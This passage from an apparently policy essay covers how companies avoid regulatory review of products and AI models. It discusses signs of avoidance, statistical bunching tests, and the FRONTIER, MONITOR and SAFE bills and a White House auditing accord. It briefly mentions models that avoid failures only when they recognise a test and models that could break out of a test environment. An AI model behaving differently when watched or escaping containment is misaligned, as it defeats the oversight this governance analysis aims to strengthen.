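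Retesting needs a clear standard for failure. Levy and Perl propose that an authority first state the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical test then estimates an upper limit on the product's actual failure rate, and anyone can later repeat the test against the same standard to confirm or refute the certificate. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals. But it measures failures caused by random variation in the inputs, so it would miss failures that a model avoids only when it recognises a test, or that a user could find by deliberately searching for weaknesses.

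Data from ordinary use can reveal problems that neither kind of test was designed to find. New cars in the EU have had to record their actual fuel consumption since 2021. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars were emitting about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids were emitting about 3.5 times their official figures, largely because owners charged them less often than assumed in the test. An AI developer could make a similar comparison by checking how long customers let a model work, which tools they connect and how often they get past its safeguards. If actual use differs greatly from the conditions of the official test, the developer should test the model again under conditions that match that use.

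## Recognising avoidance and choosing a response

When a product escapes review, or does more in use than it did in the test, an authority has to decide what happened. The maker may have designed the product to avoid scrutiny, or an ordinary engineering choice may have had the same effect. An assessor can start with five questions:

1. Does the design make the product worse without improving anything else?
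2. Did the maker adopt it after the rule appeared?
3. Do the maker's own documents name review as a reason?
4. Did the risk fall as much as the scrutiny did?
5. Would the maker keep the design if the rule were gone?

Lost performance is often the easiest sign of avoidance to check, because outsiders can measure it. Nvidia's A800 was much the same chip as the A100 but had slower connections, which no customer would have asked for. A smaller AI model is a more ambiguous sign, because it also costs less to run.

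The timing of a change is useful evidence of avoidance only where changes are rare. A developer that releases a model every two months will have released one within two months of any new law. Developers also hear about rules long before they take effect, so an assessor should look back at least as far as the first published draft.

Documents are the best evidence of motive, as Boeing's emails about the 737 MAX showed. But investigators usually obtain such documents only after a disaster, and a company that expects an inspection may write less down. Finding no incriminating email is therefore weak evidence that the company wasn't avoiding review, unless the assessor has read the planning papers in which engineers would normally have explained the design choice.

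The products a company sells in other countries may show roughly what it would have built without the rule. DJI, for example, sold its 199-gram drone only in Japan, where the limit was 200 grams. A change in the rule can be just as revealing, as when Bouncy Castle began offering patches months after FedRAMP started to accept them. For AI, an assessor could compare the version a developer sells under the law with the versions it sells elsewhere or gives its own staff.

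The authority should assess risk separately from the developer's motive. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of pathogens only to escape a review, the authority should still leave the case alone. If better training methods let an equally dangerous model fall below a compute limit, the authority should update its rule, even though the developer has done nothing wrong.

### A coding agent that pauses

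Suppose a law requires a new assessment for any AI agent that can work for more than eight hours without a person's consent. One company's coding agent used to run for 20 hours. A month after the law passes, the company makes the agent stop at seven hours and fifty minutes and show a "Continue" button.

Customers lose time whenever the agent stops at night and nobody is there to click. In countries without the law, the company still sells the version that runs for 20 hours. These facts make avoidance very likely, even without an email in which the company admits it.

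Whether the pause is harmful depends on how people use the button. If 97% of logged users click within five seconds, they cannot have read eight hours of work, and the agent is about as dangerous as before. But if users look through the work and stop one run in fifteen, the company has avoided the review by making its product safer.

An assessor should be careful about counting signs of avoidance as separate evidence when one innocent cause could explain them all. If a chip shortage forced a developer to train a smaller model in the month a law took effect, the shortage would explain both the weaker performance and the suspicious timing, so the two signs together would be hardly better evidence of avoidance than either alone.

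### Too few models to count

Bunching can reveal avoidance that no single product would. Suppose an economist expects 10 products in a narrow band below a limit and finds 18. If products land in the band independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of finding exactly *k* products when the expected number is *λ* is then

P(*k*) = e^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* ÷ *k*!

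With *λ* = 10, the probabilities for 18 or more add up to about 1.4%, so chance is a poor explanation.

For the largest AI models, the economist might expect 2 models and find 4. That is a proportionally larger excess, but chance would produce one at least that large about 14% of the time. The economist would need to find 6 models, three times the expected number, for the probability to fall below 2%.

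With so few frontier models, an economist would have to guess the expected number, whereas Ito and Sallee could estimate it for Japanese cars. The probability of finding four or more models would be about 2% if the right number was one, but 35% if it was three.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. AI developers buy the same chips, copy each other's methods and release models in families of similar size, so their models may cluster even without a law. Groups of four would then appear by chance more than 14% of the time. An analyst who checks ten unrelated limits, each with a 1.4% chance of a false alarm, has about a 13% chance of getting at least one.

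Even a convincing cluster is weak evidence against any one company. If 18 products appear where 10 were expected, about eight moved, so a product picked at random from the group would more likely than not have been there anyway. The authority can use the cluster to decide whom to inspect or whether to redraw the limit, but it would need other evidence to accuse a particular maker.

### What each response prevents and invites

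| Response | Prevents | Costs | Newly invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations that rise gradually | A large saving from a tiny change | More complicated rules | Small reductions that are hard to see |
| Anti-avoidance clause | Changes whose only real purpose is to escape a rule | Uncertainty for honest makers | Invented business reasons |
| Limit on cumulative change | Drift through many small updates | Keeping old versions for comparison | Launching a "separate" product to restart the count |
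| Periodic review, whatever has changed | Neglect of products whose makers report no change | Reviews of products that are still fine | Large changes just after a review |
| Regulating the company | Splitting or renaming models | Duties for harmless projects at large firms | Moving work to firms below the limit |
| Resident evaluators | Showing the authority a special version | Skilled staff and access to secrets | Doing sensitive work at another site |
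| Incident reporting | Hiding failures that a review missed | False alarms | Slow investigations |
| Liability | Profit from avoidance that leaves the danger in place | Lawsuits, and caution about useful products | Subsidiaries too poor to pay |

Gradual obligations reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold. Suppose duties that cost a developer 12 million begin all at once at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ could save the whole 12 million by trimming it slightly. If the cost instead rose in a straight line, from nothing at 0.5 × 10²⁵ to 12 million at 2 × 10²⁵, trimming the run to 10²⁵ would save only 0.8 million. This works for duties that can be increased by degrees, such as days of testing, but not for duties that either apply or don't, such as reporting an incident.

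An anti-avoidance clause lets an authority disregard a step that has no real purpose except to escape the rule. Britain's tax law has had a general clause of this kind since 2013, but it covers only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. This high standard protects honest taxpayers but catches only extreme schemes. A similar clause for AI would usually not catch a developer with a mixed motive, such as saving both compute and paperwork. Advance rulings, like those Ford must now request from customs, would help unsure developers if the authority answered quickly.

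Liability makes a maker account for risk that its ordinary calculation leaves out. In the invented example at the start, avoiding review saved the maker 3 million. Suppose the redesign also leaves in place a flaw that the review would have removed, with a 1% chance of causing 500 million in damage. If the maker has to pay for that damage, its expected payment is 5 million and the redesign is no longer profitable. But if the maker has only 200 million in assets, it can't pay more than that, so its expected payment falls to 2 million and the redesign is profitable again. Insurance requirements would help with ordinary accidents, though no insurer could cover the largest disasters that AI laws try to prevent.

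Incident reports reveal problems regardless of how a product got to market. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the main elements of frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Deciding what to report is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

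### Regulating the company

If a law attaches its duties to the developer, nobody has to decide whether each update makes a new model. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, attaches its strictest duties this way. Trahan has since revised the bill.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "very large" developer as one that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It must hire a licensed *independent verification organisation* to assess its safety practices continuously, including its internal use of its models. The organisation reports to the government at least every six months. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that it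 follows the framework.

Under these rules, a developer gains nothing by splitting one improvement into six or by keeping an old name on a new model, because the verifier examines the whole company. The bill also counts affiliates together, so moving a project into a subsidiary doesn't help. A small university laboratory would be exempt from the strictest duties even if it trained an unusually large model. This exemption spares the laboratory a heavy expense, but it could be a mistake if the model were dangerous.

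The company limits also have notches. A developer needs a licensed verifier only if it exceeds both the revenue and spending limits, so one that had spent $30 billion but earned only $4 billion would not need one. A laboratory that sold almost nothing and used its models only to build better ones could avoid even the duties of a "large" developer. It would still have to report serious incidents, but not send the government regular summaries of the risks from its internal use. To cover such a laboratory, a law would have to apply to any company that exceeds either limit.

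Officials can raise the bill's limits by regulation but cannot lower them. This protects small firms from being gradually brought under the bill, but if training gets cheaper, Congress would have to pass another law to cover models that cost less but are equally dangerous.

The Foundation for American Innovation supports licensed verifiers because they can update their methods as AI changes, whereas technical standards written into law soon go out of date. However, the developer chooses its verifier and may prefer a lenient one. The bill counters this with rules on conflicts of interest. A verifier can also lose its licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

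All this depends on a capable regulator to license the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that an earlier draft authorised $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts, while the July bill did little more than define the new official's post.

### What counts as a changed model

Company rules don't entirely remove the problem of changed models. Under the July text, any frontier model developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model or one with a *substantial modification*. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, one that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are a new fine-tuning option, the release of the weights and a new feature.

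This definition covers changes that a rule about weights would miss, such as giving an old model a new tool. But it is less clear about retraining, because a developer could train a model further, offer it through the same service and argue that its deployment had not changed. Elsewhere the bill lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with "other substantial modification", which suggests that its drafters meant to include them. The definition is also somewhat circular, because a change counts only if it calls for an assessment, and someone must first decide whether it does. The regulator would have 180 days to write criteria, and each large developer would describe in its framework how it applies them. This is better than California's approach, where developers choose the criteria themselves.

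The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for a frontier model includes compute used for later fine-tuning. The July text does not mention distillation, so a student model trained with less compute could fall outside the reporting rule even if its teacher was covered. The bill also does not count sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, so a developer might give thousands of customers early access and call it evaluation. To decide whether it is, the regulator could ask whether those customers pay and use the results in their work.

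The bill also requires a developer to report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. A company that investigates slowly may therefore get a later deadline. A rule could instead start the clock at the first alert and let the company correct the report afterwards, though this would produce many false alarms.

### MONITOR and SAFE

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with FRONTIER and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

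MONITOR would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The definition of a changed model would therefore matter even more than under FRONTIER, because a developer that could present a successor as an update might avoid a licence application as well as a published report. Much like Boeing, it could keep extending one approval. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by requiring every version to be compared with the last one that went through the full process.

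MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent organisations for testing, whereas SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to require independent evaluation before either step. Testing before internal use matters because a model can help to build its successor, or break out of a test environment, before it is released.

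Resident evaluators can see that a model has changed without waiting for the company to classify the change. They can also compare the version being tested with the one staff use. But evaluators who work beside the same engineers for years may come to share their view of what is reasonable. The US nuclear regulator, which has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the 1970s, limits how long each one stays at a site. AI evaluators would need similar rotation, but few people have the right skills.

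SAFE would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. This would be a cumulative change limit for a whole company, and would stop a developer from dividing a large gain into small releases. But CAISI would have to choose a measure of growth, with the same difficulties as in Amodei's proposed wait.

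The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so companies that use less well-known routes around review would still have a reason to look for dangers. Representative Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said the bill would be a "floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

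Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but they object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in early 2027, those measures would start in the second half of 2028. Developers could use the delay to hire staff and prepare for the tests, but also to arrange their products and companies around the rules. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, so officials could act on the worst cases if they learned of them.

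The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal under which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses the deadline. The deadline protects developers from waiting indefinitely, but an understaffed agency would let models through without a complete evaluation. Several developers submitting at once could also overload the agency without intending to.

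### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. In December 2026, they agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The controls are meant to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

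The accord applies to companies, so the signatories cannot avoid it by keeping a model below a compute threshold. It can also take effect long before SAFE's main measures could. But the December deadline is only for hiring an auditor, and the accord sets no date for finishing the audit. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review of one product. The accord would be much more informative if each company published what its auditor may examine, which models the audit covers and when the auditor will report.

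A developer can also choose not to sign. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff supports independent monitors inside AI companies and argues that legislation should require all such companies to have them. A law would prevent careless firms from gaining an advantage by staying out. The voluntary version could still show lawmakers what access auditors need before they legislate.

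### The case for less review

In *Regulating the Innovators* (2023), the economist Parker Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved types of medical device into a less strictly regulated class. Rogers compared these types with similar ones whose class stayed the same, before and after each move. Some went from Class III to Class II, so their makers no longer needed full approval. Others went from Class II to Class I, where most devices do not need clearance.

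After the moves, companies produced more new technology of the affected types, and its quality rose. The increase was particularly strong among small and inexperienced firms. More companies entered these markets, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell. Rogers found no measurable increase in serious injuries and deaths from defective devices, and for some types the rate fell significantly.

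The risk of lawsuits may explain the fall. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that full approval protects a maker from many claims under state law. A maker whose product moves to a lighter class loses some of that protection, so it has more to gain from preventing injuries. If this explanation is right, the study supports replacing some review with liability more than it supports removing review without a replacement.

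The FDA also did not choose the devices at random. It tends to move types of device to lighter regulation when doctors have used them for years and it understands their dangers. The results are good evidence for regulating familiar products more lightly, such as software that reformats scans, but they do not show that a new kind of AI model would be safe without review. A study of ordinary injuries would not detect a very rare disaster either.

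Small firms have a particularly strong case for relief because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Yew and colleagues cited estimates of up to €400,000 for one system. The top estimate equals 20% of revenue for a product with €2 million in sales, but 0.02% for one with €2 billion. A small company may respond by abandoning a useful product or selling itself to a larger company. Company-based rules with high thresholds help small companies avoid both outcomes, though customers of the largest developers still pay for the review.

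### The case for review before sale

Pelvic mesh was withdrawn too late for the women it had already injured. Withdrawing an AI model can also fail if the developer has published its weights, since nobody can recall every copy.

Broader evidence comes from comparing Europe with the United States, which at the time generally required more clinical evidence before sale. Hwang and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2016) followed heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that Europe had approved between 2005 and 2010. Of those that reached the European market first, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those that the United States approved first. After adjustment for other differences, the rate was nearly three times as high. Makers may have launched their riskier devices in Europe first, so stricter American review probably explains only part of the gap, but the result is still good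 evidence that review before sale has some benefit.

The findings of Rogers and of Hwang and colleagues are compatible, because Rogers studied types of device that the FDA had come to consider suitable for lighter control, while Hwang and colleagues studied individual devices when they were new. Together, the studies suggest that an authority should review new kinds of product thoroughly and relax its requirements as evidence accumulates.

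Whether updates should be reviewed depends on how often they go wrong and how long a review takes. Suppose a hospital network uses software that finds tumours. A good update would prevent 200 missed tumours a year, and a bad one would cause 1,000 extra misses before anyone noticed. A five-month review that catches every bad update would also delay each good one, leading to about 83 misses that the update would have prevented. If one update in 20 is bad, review causes about 79 misses per update on average and prevents 50, so patients would be better off without it.

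If one update in ten is bad, the same review causes 75 misses and prevents 100. A review shortened to two months would cause about 32 and prevent 50, even if only one update in 20 is bad. Releasing each update to a few hospitals first would also reduce the harm from a bad one, as would a predetermined change control plan with good tests. To choose between these options, an authority needs to record how many updates its reviews reject, how serious the flaws were, and how long makers wait.
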